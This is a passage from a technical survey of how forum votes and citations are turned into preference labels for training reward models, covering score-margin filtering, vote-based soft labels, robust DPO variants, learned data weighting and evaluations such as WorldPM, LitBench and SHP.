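*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) uses neither approach. It labels a Reddit comment as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of its parent comment's score. This adjusts for the size of the community, but it applies the same threshold to a reply written five minutes after its parent and one written the next day. The rule is also very lenient for replies to obscure comments. If the parent has a score of 2, the threshold is 0.8, so a reply that nobody has voted on passes with its starting score of 1.

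### Papers paired by citations

Citations have some of the same problems as votes. Older papers have had more time to collect them, large fields produce more of them, and well-known authors get more attention. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of two papers would have more citations, using 720,341 pairs matched by subfield and approximate publication time. In each pair, the more-cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total.

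As with DialogRPT, either paper in a pair can win, so publication order does not perfectly predict the label. Recent papers must be matched more closely by date, though. Tong and colleagues took citation counts for their 2025 papers on July 22, 2026, when a paper from January 2025 had been collecting citations for about 18 months, more than twice as long as one from December. For this test, they required both papers in a pair to come from the same month and used each paper only once.

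They also tested whether the models relied on an author's reputation, which forum datasets rarely control for. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subfield. They matched another 245 pairs by topic, using titles and abstracts. Training improved the accuracy of their two main models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these two sets, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the ordinary test. The models had learned something beyond who wrote a paper and what it was about, but the smaller gains suggest that authorship and topic may explain part of their success. The sets also used different score margins, so the comparison isn't exact.

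Tong and colleagues accounted for the remaining difference in time by telling the model when each paper came out, so that it can attribute some of an older paper's citations to age rather than content. When they later used the model to compare new research ideas, they left out the dates and told it to assume both papers came out at the same time.

A developer could do the same with forum answers, but only if the training pairs include both earlier and later winners. If the pairs were chosen by the timing rule, the posting times would reveal every label. Even with suitable pairs, the extra information could do harm. Scott and Roberts found that a reward model given Reddit metadata predicted scores better than one given only the conversation, but the language models trained with it performed worse.

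## Whether pairs with close scores should be dropped, weighted or kept

Even when pairs are chosen by posting time, many have close scores, like the comments about sugar with 15 and 14, and their order could easily be due to chance. LitBench dropped such pairs by requiring a 25% margin. But close pairs make up much of the data, and the two experiments that test vote margins most directly gave conflicting results on whether dropping them helps.

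### Two experiments on vote margins

Stanford's experiment with its cooking data supports dropping close pairs. The experiment used FLAN-T5-xl, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Training only on pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, with at most five pairs per post, raised accuracy on test pairs with ratios below 3.5. Those test pairs included some with ratios below 2, which the filter had removed from the training data. Stanford saw no real downside at higher ratios.

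In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs into four bands by the difference between the two scores, trained a model on each band and tested it on five outside benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Benchmark | Difference of 1–2 | Difference of 3–5 | Difference of 6–10 | Difference of 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
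| PPE-Objective | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| RMB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

PPE-Human consists of people's choices between chatbots' answers on the website Chatbot Arena, and PPE-Objective pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgements, which people then checked. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and some of its wrong answers are deliberately misleading. RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and its chat questions test whether a model can detect inserted factual errors.

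Wang and colleagues conclude that score differences don't affect performance. The averages over the five benchmarks support this, ranging only from 70.3 to 71.3. But from the smallest score gaps to the largest, results on RewardBench rise by 5.3 points and results on RM-Bench fall by 4.1. When the same team divided its data by topic, results on these two benchmarks varied by less than 3 points. The effects of the score gap may therefore be real but cancel out in the average. This is uncertain because the paper gives no error ranges for the table and doesn't say how many pairs each band contained.

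### Why the results may differ

Stanford measured closeness by the ratio of the scores, and Wang and colleagues by the difference. A pair can be close by one measure but not by the other, and neither measure shows how likely the order is to be due to chance. The last column below shows how often two equally liked Reddit comments would split their votes at least as unevenly as in each row, if they had the same exposure and nobody downvoted.

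| Scores | Difference | Ratio | Stanford's twofold rule | *WorldPM* band | Chance of such a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 14 | 1 | 1.1 | drops | 1–2 | 100% |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 2.0 | keeps | 1–2 | 63% |
| 20 and 10 | 10 | 2.0 | keeps | 6–10 | 9% |
| 101 and 60 | 41 | 1.7 | drops | 11 or more | 0.2% |

The twofold rule keeps a pair with scores of 4 and 2, a gap that is very weak evidence, but drops a pair with scores of 101 and 60, even though chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. A better filter would divide the difference in scores by the square root of the total votes, since chance variation grows with that square root.

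Wang and colleagues count the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote on Stack Exchange, so a difference of 1 there may mean that the votes were tied and the asker picked the answer that worked. A difference of 1 on Reddit never means this. Stack Exchange posts also typically have fewer than six answers, so each answer appears in few pairs. A limit on pairs per post, which may have produced some of Stanford's gain, would matter less there than on Reddit.

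The tests also measure different things. Stanford's test pairs came from the same subreddit as its training pairs, so a model scored well if it predicted that subreddit's votes, whatever the reason for them. The outside benchmarks contain chatbots' answers, judged mostly by other people or by programs. Cleaner vote labels should help more on tests like Stanford's than on the outside benchmarks.

The amount of data may matter most. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the usual Bradley-Terry loss pulls a model towards the share of comparisons that each answer wins in the data. Suppose answers like "I halve the sugar" beat answers like "I cut it by a third" in half of all threads and lose in the other half. Although the yes-or-no labels contradict one another, a model trained on many such pairs can learn a probability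 of about 0.5, which means the two kinds of answer are about equally good. With few pairs, or many passes over the same ones, it may memorise each label instead.

Pukdee and colleagues also ran a simulation with known true scores, comparing learning from those scores with learning from evenly spaced scores in the same order. Even spacing gave much higher accuracy when there were few training pairs, mainly on items whose original scores were close. The advantage shrank as they added data. This fits with wide margins helping in Stanford's 45,710 cooking pairs but helping little in a much larger collection, although the simulation involved only 16 items.

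Dropping close pairs can also leave gaps in the training data. If most of the remaining pairs set an excellent answer against a poor one, the model gets little training in telling two good answers apart, which best-of-N sampling requires. Pukdee and colleagues measured how well different datasets covered the comparisons in a test drawn from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers, and trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each dataset. The model trained on SHP separated winners from losers by the smallest margins, but SHP covered the test comparisons much better than two safety-focused datasets with larger margins. The SHP model was right on 78.4% of test pairs, against 74.0% and 74.8% for the models trained on the safety datasets. A model trained on UltraFeedback itself did best, at 82.2%.

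### Pairs that a model finds unclear

Most preference datasets have no vote counts, so other researchers sort pairs by a model's reward gap. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which each label comes from one person. They averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair, sorted the pairs by this average and trained a new model on each tenth of the sorted data.

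Models trained on the lowest two tenths, where the ten models tended to disagree with the human label, did worse than chance on the validation set. Reversing those labels improved the results. Models trained on the next two tenths, where the gaps were near zero, were right about half the time. The rest of the data worked well, but the tenth with the widest gaps was not the best. Models quickly fitted those easy pairs and seemed to learn superficial patterns from them, and using soft labels helped.

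GPT-4's judgements broadly support this sorting. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the widest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports better results from a reward model trained only on clear, consistently learned pairs than from one trained on the full dataset.

In a simulation, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) varied the share of unclear pairs, those with a true winning probability between 0.4 and 0.6, from 10% to 80%. The trained models got worse as this share rose. Each unclear pair replaced a clear one, so the result shows that unclear pairs are less useful for training than clear ones, but not that a developer who has both kinds would gain by dropping the unclear ones.

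Some evidence from SHP itself points in the opposite direction. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, chose pairs using a chatbot already trained on preferences. They defined a comment's reward as how much that training had raised its probability, then kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gap between winner and loser. A reward model trained on this tenth scored 70.6% on RewardBench, compared with 70.1% for the full dataset and 68.8% for a random tenth.

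Qi and colleagues argue that a model learns more from pairs with small gaps because they produce larger updates. But they ranked pairs by the signed gap, so their selection starts with pairs in which the chatbot favoured the lower-scored comment. In HH-RLHF, pairs of roughly this kind did the most damage. The selected tenth also beat the full dataset by only half a point, with no error range given, and did worse on ordinary chat and reasoning.

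None of these four studies settles whether to drop, weight or keep pairs with close vote scores, because a pair can have a large gap in votes and a small gap in a model's reward, or the reverse. For example, a reward model may rate a joke with 200 votes and an explanation with 80 about equally.

### Soft labels from vote counts

A soft label keeps a close pair but lowers the confidence of its label. Cho and colleagues call their version vote-based preference optimization. If v₁ and v₂ are the scores of two comments, the probability that the first is better is

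p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

The formula is a Bayesian average with a Beta(c, c) prior, which favours neither comment, and it treats each vote as one person's choice between the two. With c = 1, it gives 0.91 for scores of 101 and 9, 0.60 for 14 and 9, and 0.52 for 15 and 14. A larger c moves all three closer to 0.5.

The loss then includes both possible outcomes:

loss = −p log P(first beats second) − (1 − p) log P(second beats first).

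This loss is smallest when the reward gap equals log(p / (1 − p)), or log((v₁ + c) / (v₂ + c)). That gap is 2.32 for scores of 101 and 9, but 0.06 for scores of 15 and 14. Once the model reaches the gap, training on the pair no longer widens it, whereas training on a yes-or-no label would keep widening it indefinitely.

Cho and colleagues tested the idea on SHP with direct preference optimization (DPO) and identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Instead, an answer's reward is based on how much training has changed the chatbot's probability of giving it. IPO is a variant that aims for a fixed reward gap between the two answers in a pair. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained chatbot's answers with those of the same chatbot before preference training. The table shows how often the trained version won, with standard deviations.

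| Chatbot and method | SHP prompts, yes-or-no labels | SHP prompts, soft labels | Alpaca Farm prompts, yes-or-no labels | Alpaca Farm prompts, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 52.9 ± 2.0 | 53.4 ± 2.1 | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 57.1 ± 1.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, IPO | 50.9 ± 2.1 | 54.8 ± 2.1 | 56.4 ± 1.5 | 56.5 ± 1.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, DPO | 42.1 ± 2.2 | 51.8 ± 2.2 | 32.7 ± 1.5 | 55.4 ± 1.6 |
| LLaMA 7B, IPO | 48.8 ± 2.3 | 49.6 ± 2.3 | 51.9 ± 1.6 | 51.7 ± 1.5 |

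LLaMA with IPO did slightly worse with soft labels on Alpaca Farm, a set of general instructions, although Cho and colleagues say that soft labels do better throughout. Only the two gains for LLaMA with DPO are clearly larger than the error ranges. In both cases, training on yes-or-no labels had left the chatbot worse than before training, because its rewards kept growing without limit. Soft labels prevented this, but any method that stops the rewards from growing might do the same.

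Soft labels also give more weight to pairs with large vote gaps, whose preferred comments were about 15% longer than those in pairs with small gaps. The chatbots trained on soft labels wrote longer answers too. After a correction for length, LLaMA trained with DPO and soft labels won 41.4% of comparisons on SHP prompts. This was better than the 28.0% with yes-or-no labels but still worse than the untrained version.

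### Assuming the same error rate for every pair

Conservative DPO uses a simpler soft label. It assumes that a fixed share ε of all labels is wrong and sets p to 1 − ε for every pair, regardless of the votes. With ε at 0.1, the reward gap that minimises the loss is 2.2 whether the scores are 101 and 9 or 15 and 14.

Robust DPO makes a stronger correction. If L is the loss with the recorded label and L′ the loss with the label reversed, it uses

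((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

When a share ε of labels is wrong at random, the average of this expression equals the average loss on correct labels. The correction requires knowing ε, which *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) criticises as a strong assumption. The paper instead requires a smaller reward gap for pairs that the model does not clearly separate, which amounts to using a different soft label for each pair.

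Cho and colleagues tested both fixed-rate methods on SHP. For LLaMA, conservative DPO with ε = 0.3 won 48.4% of comparisons on SHP prompts and 52.1% on Alpaca Farm. Soft labels based on votes scored about 3.4 points higher on each, but these gains are only 1.1 and 1.5 times the combined standard deviation, respectively, if the errors are independent. Softening the labels by a fixed amount therefore produced most of the large improvement over plain DPO, and little of it can be clearly attributed to the votes.

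The evidence for using vote counts is stronger with Pythia, where conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO at both error rates tested and vote-based labels did not. Robust DPO did worse than plain DPO in all eight comparisons. The error rates may have been wrong, or a single rate may not describe both very close and very uneven pairs. Researchers could isolate the value of the votes by shuffling the soft labels among the pairs, so that the labels stay just as soft on average but no longer match the votes.

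### What the soft-label formula leaves out

The soft-label formula treats every voter as having chosen between the two comments, but readers vote on each comment separately, so the same two scores can fit very different results in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 1,000 people read both comments, 100 upvote the first and 60 upvote the second. The formula gives the first comment a label of 0.62. If everyone who upvoted the second also upvoted the first, 40 people favoured the first and nobody favoured the second. If no one upvoted both, the split among voters was 100 to 60. In either case, at least 840 people upvoted neither, and they might have preferred either comment if asked to choose.

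The formula is also a poor measure of how certain the order is. It gives 0.63 both for scores of 4 and 2 and for scores of 101 and 60, although chance could easily produce the first difference and would almost never produce the second. The 0.63 is closer to an estimate of how the votes would divide than to the probability that the label is right.

Unequal exposure causes a further error. If two comments earn votes at the same rate per viewer but ten times as many people see the first, scores of 100 and 10 give a soft label of 0.90 when the correct value is about 0.5. The timing rule reduces this problem in SHP, but developers who apply the formula to pairs chosen without regard to time don't get that benefit. Where the rule works as intended, the winner's lead in approval is at least as large as its lead in votes, so the soft label may be too cautious.

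Reddit's net scores also look more precise than they are, because they don't show the upvotes and downvotes that cancelled out. A net score can also be negative, and a score of −5 with c = 1 would give a meaningless probability. SHP avoids this only by excluding comments with scores below 2.

### Larger margins for larger leads

Instead of changing the label, a developer can change how far apart the rewards have to be. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, did this with 905,000 posts from Stack Exchange. Each post had to contain at least one pair of answers in which the higher had 30% more upvotes than the lower. Their loss for a pair is

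max(0, m − (r(better) − r(worse))), where m = log₁₀(votes for better / votes for worse).

Once the reward gap reaches m, the loss is zero and the pair stops affecting the model. The required gap is 0.11 for a 30% lead, 0.30 for a twofold lead and 1 for a tenfold lead. It is only 0.03 for 15 votes against 14, so a close pair has little influence even if it stays in the data. Rosset and colleagues found that this margin worked best.

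The margin and the target reward gap under Cho and colleagues' soft labels are both logarithms of the vote ratio, differing only in the constant c and the base. If the ratio reflects exposure or a taste for jokes, both methods therefore train the model to learn that error more strongly when the ratio is larger.

Votes weren't sufficient on their own, even with a sensible margin between scores. Rosset and colleagues asked people to compare language models' answers to difficult research questions, with at least three judges per pair. A model trained only on upvotes agreed with the majority on 38.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It had apparently learned from human-written forum answers to give low scores to the chatbot style that people liked. Agreement rose to 66.8% after the researchers added pairs built to teach relevance, truthfulness, use of evidence and thoroughness.

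### Random errors and systematic errors

The choice between dropping and keeping close pairs depends partly on what kind of errors they contain. Suppose readers would prefer answers of one kind to answers of another in a share q of comparisons, and chance reverses a share ε of the labels, whatever the answers contain. The first kind then wins a recorded share of

q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(q − 1/2).

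As long as the error rate ε is below one half, random errors make the preference look weaker but don't reverse it, so the recorded share stays on the same side of one half as the true share q. Measuring the preference as precisely as with error-free labels takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many if 20% of labels are wrong and 6.3 times as many if 30% are.

The earlier estimates for expected scores show roughly how informative a close pair is. With equal exposure, the better answer leads in about 68% of pairs with expected scores of 12 and 10, and in 97% of those with 20 and 10. By the same formula, about seven of the closer pairs carry as much information as one of the wider pairs. Dropping close pairs therefore makes sense if a developer can train on only a fixed number of pairs and has enough wide ones. If the developer can train on both, it is better to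 keep the close pairs and give them less weight.

More data doesn't correct a systematic error. If jokes outscore careful explanations in 80% of the pairs that contain one of each, going from a hundred such pairs to a million only makes the estimate of that 80% more precise. Pukdee and colleagues' result applies here too, since a model converges on the preferences in its data whether or not they match the target quality. Insecure code, famous authors and early comments can all produce such errors.

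Close pairs probably contain a large share of the random errors, because a few votes can reverse their order. Chance rarely reverses the order of pairs with wide gaps, so most of their wrong labels are systematic errors. Filtering by score margin therefore mainly removes random errors, which a large dataset could outweigh anyway, and leaves most of the systematic ones. The filter might help with a small dataset but do little with a large one. This may also explain why the *WorldPM* models trained on the widest gaps were the worst at RM-Bench, but the differences between models trained on different gap sizes are too small and uncertain to show this.

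### Learning the weights from trusted pairs

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to set weights without choosing a margin in advance. The method needs a small target set whose labels the developer trusts. Each training pair has a weight that multiplies its loss and starts at 1. After a stretch of training, the method calculates how a slight change in each weight would have changed the model's error on the target set. It raises the weights of pairs that reduce this error, lowers those of pairs that increase it, and repeats the process.

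Driss and colleagues tested this on 155,577 preferences from users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Learned weights lowered the average loss on unseen pairs from 0.663 to 0.557 for a target set of science, mathematics and coding questions. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693, so the weights more than quadrupled the improvement over that baseline. When the researchers mixed in pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, the method usually recovered the lost performance by giving those pairs less weight.

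Learning one weight per pair would take a lot of computation for millions of forum pairs. Another version uses a simple formula to calculate the weight from a numerical representation of the prompt and the two answers, so it also works on new pairs. Weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters still helped when training models of up to 7 billion.

They also proved that weighting can correct some systematic errors that additional data cannot. In their example, one half of a large source has correct labels and the other half has labels that are slightly wrong in a consistent way. A model trained on the whole source and then on a few correct examples keeps some error, however large the source becomes. If the developer instead uses those few examples to select the best part of the source, the error goes to zero. The proof assumes that the selection is perfect and that a part with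 correct labels exists. If voters in every subreddit in a dataset favored jokes over explanations in the same way, the dataset would have no such part.

A developer could adapt Driss and colleagues' method, which didn't use forum votes, by having outside raters compare some pairs without seeing the scores. The weighting formula could then use the score ratio, the total votes, the time between the answers and the subreddit as well as the text. It might give low weight to a wide score gap in a subreddit where people vote for jokes, and to a difference of 1 on Reddit but not on Stack Exchange.

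The target set doesn't have to be very large. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues used 250 of their trusted pairs to set the weights and the rest for ordinary training, which worked better than training on all of them directly. Comparing 250 pairs at two minutes each takes a little over eight hours. But the learned weights reproduce the raters' preferences. If the raters can't recognise a confident mistake in an answer, the method will give more weight to pairs in which voters also missed such mistakes.

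## What reward models trained on votes have learned

Developers can measure how well a vote-trained reward model has learned community approval by checking whether it predicts the higher-scored answer in pairs it never trained on. Checking whether it agrees with judgments made outside the forum gives better evidence that it has learned helpfulness or correctness.

### Predicting held-out votes

Stanford trained a model with about 3 billion parameters on all 18 subreddits in SHP. The model picked the higher-scored comment in 72% to 73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy on individual subreddits ranged from 65% to 80%. Size made little difference in the two models that Stanford released, which it also trained on part of HH-RLHF. The one with 3 billion parameters was right on 72.8% of test pairs, and the one with 780 million was right on 72.0%.

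Random errors in the test labels limit how high these figures can go. Suppose 20% of the labels were reversed at random. A model that always identified the comment readers liked better would then score only 80%, and a model that scored 72.8% would have identified it in 88% of pairs. This calculation doesn't apply to systematic errors. When the training and test pairs share one, such as the timing rule's bias toward late comments in SHP, a model that learns it scores higher on the test.

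Stanford warns that accuracy is poor when the training and test subreddits are unrelated, as when a model trains on cooking questions and then scores answers about cars, but gives no figure. If the model had mainly learned general signs of a helpful answer, such as clarity and completeness, it should have been more accurate on unrelated subreddits. So much of its accuracy probably comes from knowledge of the subject or from the tastes of one community.

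On LitBench's 2,480 test pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, the best reward model that Fein and colleagues trained was right 78% of the time. The best judge without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 73% of the time, and GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models reached 70% or 71%. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts for these judges, three of which asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and used whichever worked best for each family of models. The judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

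To find out what won votes, they also trained a much simpler model on 32 text features, which a language model then described in words. The simpler model was right on 61.2% of held-out pairs. Stories with wit, dark humour or a character's inner thoughts tended to win, while those with long passages of world-building tended to lose. The researchers also read 50 pairs themselves and noticed that winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. These are reasonable things to like in a short story, but people scrolling through a forum may value them more than other readers do.

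### Readers outside the forum

Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model with new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, and the reward model ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people from a group of 46 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. They chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

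That is a small lead for the widest gap in the model's scores. Best-of-N sampling would replace a typical story with the top one, so the benefit would probably be smaller still. The result is also uncertain because there were only 40 pairs and people's answers about the same pair aren't independent. But readers may disagree so much about stories like these that no model could do much better. Fein and colleagues write in their abstract that their models' rankings match human preferences more closely, but they don't report testing another judge on these stories.

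They also tried their best model on five existing tests of writing quality:

| Test | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 53.8% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2% |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 47.8% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47.2% |

Only the first two results are clearly above chance, and over all 4,736 pairs the model was right on 52%. Most of these tests compare edited drafts of text that language models wrote, while people wrote LitBench's stories. The model may therefore judge whole human stories well but be unable to tell whether an edit improved a paragraph. The model that Rosset and colleagues trained only on upvotes had similar difficulty with chatbots' answers.

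Vote labels are probably not the only cause, because reward models trained on other data also do badly on creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test of 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese, ranging from poetry to advertisements. Trained evaluators scored each text from 0 to 3. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The researchers also removed texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length.

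Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7% on this test, and 14 language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, averaged about 65%. The 81.8% that Ying and colleagues cite for generative reward models in their comparison is one model's score on the English pairs. That model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two scored between 50% and 63%. It isn't clear that the reasoning is what helped, because in LitBench, training a generative model to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

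The results for the conventional models may also contain a copying error, since two of the four have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres. Leaving out one of those two would raise the average only to 53.5%.

What the evaluators rated is slightly unclear too. Ying and colleagues describe a single overall score, while *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, describes separate scores for creativity, style and emotional resonance.

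Ying and colleagues did not test LitBench's model, so these results don't show whether training on votes gives a model better or worse literary taste than training on other labels. LitBench's 78% is good evidence that its model learned what r/WritingPrompts voters approve of, but the evidence that other readers would agree is much weaker.

### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

The results for *WorldPM* are more encouraging, at least for correctness. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and measured their loss on outside tests as training went on. Whether more data helped depended on the type of test and the size of the model:

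| Type of test | Which answer counts as better | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | the one without a planted flaw | improved | improved | improved |
| Objective | the one shown to be correct | no gain | improved on easier sets, worsened on some harder ones | improved |
| Subjective | the one that people or GPT-4 preferred | no gain | no gain | no gain |

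The adversarial tests include answers with inserted factual errors and answers that read well but are incomplete or off topic. The loss on these tests followed a power law, falling by about the same proportion with each doubling of the training data. A model that had learned only to score confident prose highly would not have improved this way. Votes on Stack Exchange therefore seem to carry information about errors, and a model can learn more of it from more pairs.

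The objective tests cover code, mathematics, science questions and instruction following, and a program or answer key determines which answer is right. All three models were trained on the same votes, but only the largest improved throughout. It also had the most knowledge of these subjects before that training. A plausible explanation is that votes train a model to prefer answers consistent with its existing knowledge. If so, a vote-trained model will be least reliable on questions where both the voters and the underlying model lack knowledge. Code that runs correctly but is insecure could be such a case.

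The subjective tests used choices by Chatbot Arena users, ratings by trained annotators and GPT-4's judgments. The loss on these tests soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. Wang and colleagues suspect style is partly responsible, because their models came to rely less on length while many of the judges favoured long answers.

Very early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of held-out Stack Exchange pairs in which the longer answer won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter answer won. With more data, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose steadily. The model apparently relied on length at first, then learned better cues for predicting the remaining pairs. It still relied partly on length, since its predictions were more closely related to length than the votes were.

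Style doesn't fully explain the results on the subjective tests. When Wang and colleagues adjusted these tests for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one, but more training data still brought no improvement, for reasons they leave open.

The apparent benefit of more training also depends on the grader. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot write 256 answers to each prompt and let *WorldPM* models choose the best. With more training, the models chose shorter answers. The 72-billion-parameter model's scores rose until about 10 million pairs on Arena Hard, a benchmark whose automated grader is instructed to value concise answers. On Alpaca Eval, whose grader has no such instruction, its scores peaked after only 0.6 million pairs, so further training looked like overfitting.

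### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora compared

Wang and colleagues chose Stack Exchange after comparing it with Reddit and Quora. For each site, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs and tested it on the same five benchmarks they used for the score-difference bands. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly, with ArmoRM, a public reward model, for comparison.

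| Training data | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Its mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 | 72.4 |

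Stack Exchange is the best training source on every benchmark. A model trained only on its votes predicted Chatbot Arena users' choices with 62.8% accuracy on PPE-Human, slightly better than ArmoRM. Athene-70B, a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, reached only 66.4%. The 62.8% result also shows that a model can agree with people even when scale brings no gains on subjective tests.

The comparison is less fair to Reddit than it looks. Wang and colleagues don't mention a timing rule or describe selecting subreddits where people want helpful answers, as Stanford did. A head start probably distorts scores more on Reddit than on Stack Exchange, because a Reddit thread loses its audience quickly while a Stack Exchange question can collect votes for years. The table therefore shows that unfiltered Reddit votes make poor labels for these benchmarks, but votes chosen with Stanford's rules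 might do better.

A reward model trained on votes from the mathematics site did as well as one trained on votes from the whole network, even though most of the benchmarks have little to do with mathematics. Wang and colleagues conclude that general preferences transfer between subjects. Stanford's warning about unrelated subreddits seems to contradict this, but it was about predicting another community's votes, while many of these benchmarks test whether a model can tell a sound answer from a flawed one. The signs of a sound answer may carry over from mathematics to other subjects even if a model trained on votes about cooking can't predict votes about cars. Wang and colleagues also had far more training data than any single subreddit in SHP provides.

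They then tried to clean the labels by removing pairs in which an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the votes. The average for Quora rose from 62.8 to 72.2, and the average for Stack Exchange from 71.7 to 72.5. However, this filter would make even coin-flip labels useful, because it keeps only the labels that the existing model agrees with. Quora's gain may therefore come more from the existing model's preferences than from information in the votes.

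Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the discarded pairs. A model trained on the pairs with the strongest disagreement was right on only 16% to 37% of test pairs, so reversing its answers would have made it about as good as a model trained on the pairs they kept. They concluded that filtering mostly makes the new model copy the old one's judgments, and they left the Stack Exchange votes unfiltered.

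### Whose approval a model learns

Communities can disagree about the same answers. If the training data doesn't identify the community behind each vote, a reward model trained on their pooled votes learns an average that may be wrong for each of them.

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name in front of the question. They collected about 1.4 million pairs from 187 subreddits, using the timing rule, a minimum score ratio of 2 and a limit of five pairs per thread.

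| Topic | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The gains are small. Either these communities agree about most answers, or a model can usually infer the subreddit from the question. Kumar and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation, since adding the subreddit's name was less likely to improve their chatbot's answer when a classifier could easily guess the subreddit from the question.

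The subreddit's name seemed to matter more when chatbots were trained on the pairs with DPO. Raters compared answers to about 240 questions from eight subreddits. They favoured the chatbot given the subreddit's name in 46.5% of judgments and the one without it in 37.1%, and the rest were ties. On r/Conservative the figures were 50.6% and 27.6%. Giving the chatbot a random subreddit's name made its answers worse, and GPT-4 preferred them to answers written with the right name only 41% to 48% of the time.

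But Kumar and colleagues asked raters which answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit, not which one they preferred, and about 42% of the raters were new to the subreddit they judged. Fluency may also explain some of the lead, since raters marked 14.2% of the answers from the chatbot with the name as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 18.8% for the other. The experiment is evidence about what a community approves of, or what people expect it to approve of. It doesn't show that a chatbot fitted to r/Conservative gives its members more accurate or more useful answers.

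### Learning from what a community accepts

Researchers still train reward models on forum votes, as in LitBench and Scott and Roberts's *KARMA*, both from 2026. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing which of two comments scored higher. It assumes that a community's accepted replies resemble one another, so a reply close to many of them probably suits the community.

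The method first turns every past prompt and reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar texts near each other. For a new prompt, it finds the 150 most similar past prompts and collects the replies to them. It then estimates how densely these replies cluster around each candidate:

density of candidate x = average of K(x, xⱼ) over the collected replies xⱼ,

where K is close to 1 if two replies are very similar and falls towards 0 as they become less so. The candidate with the higher density becomes the preferred answer in a preference pair.

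Gerard and Volkova checked the method against the order of scores in seven of SHP's subreddits. It picked the higher-scored comment in 57% to 72% of pairs, while Stanford's larger model, which was trained on the labels, did so in 65% to 80%. The two were nearly equal on r/AskHistorians, at 72% and 74%, though that test had only 164 pairs. The gap on r/AskCulinary was 15 points.

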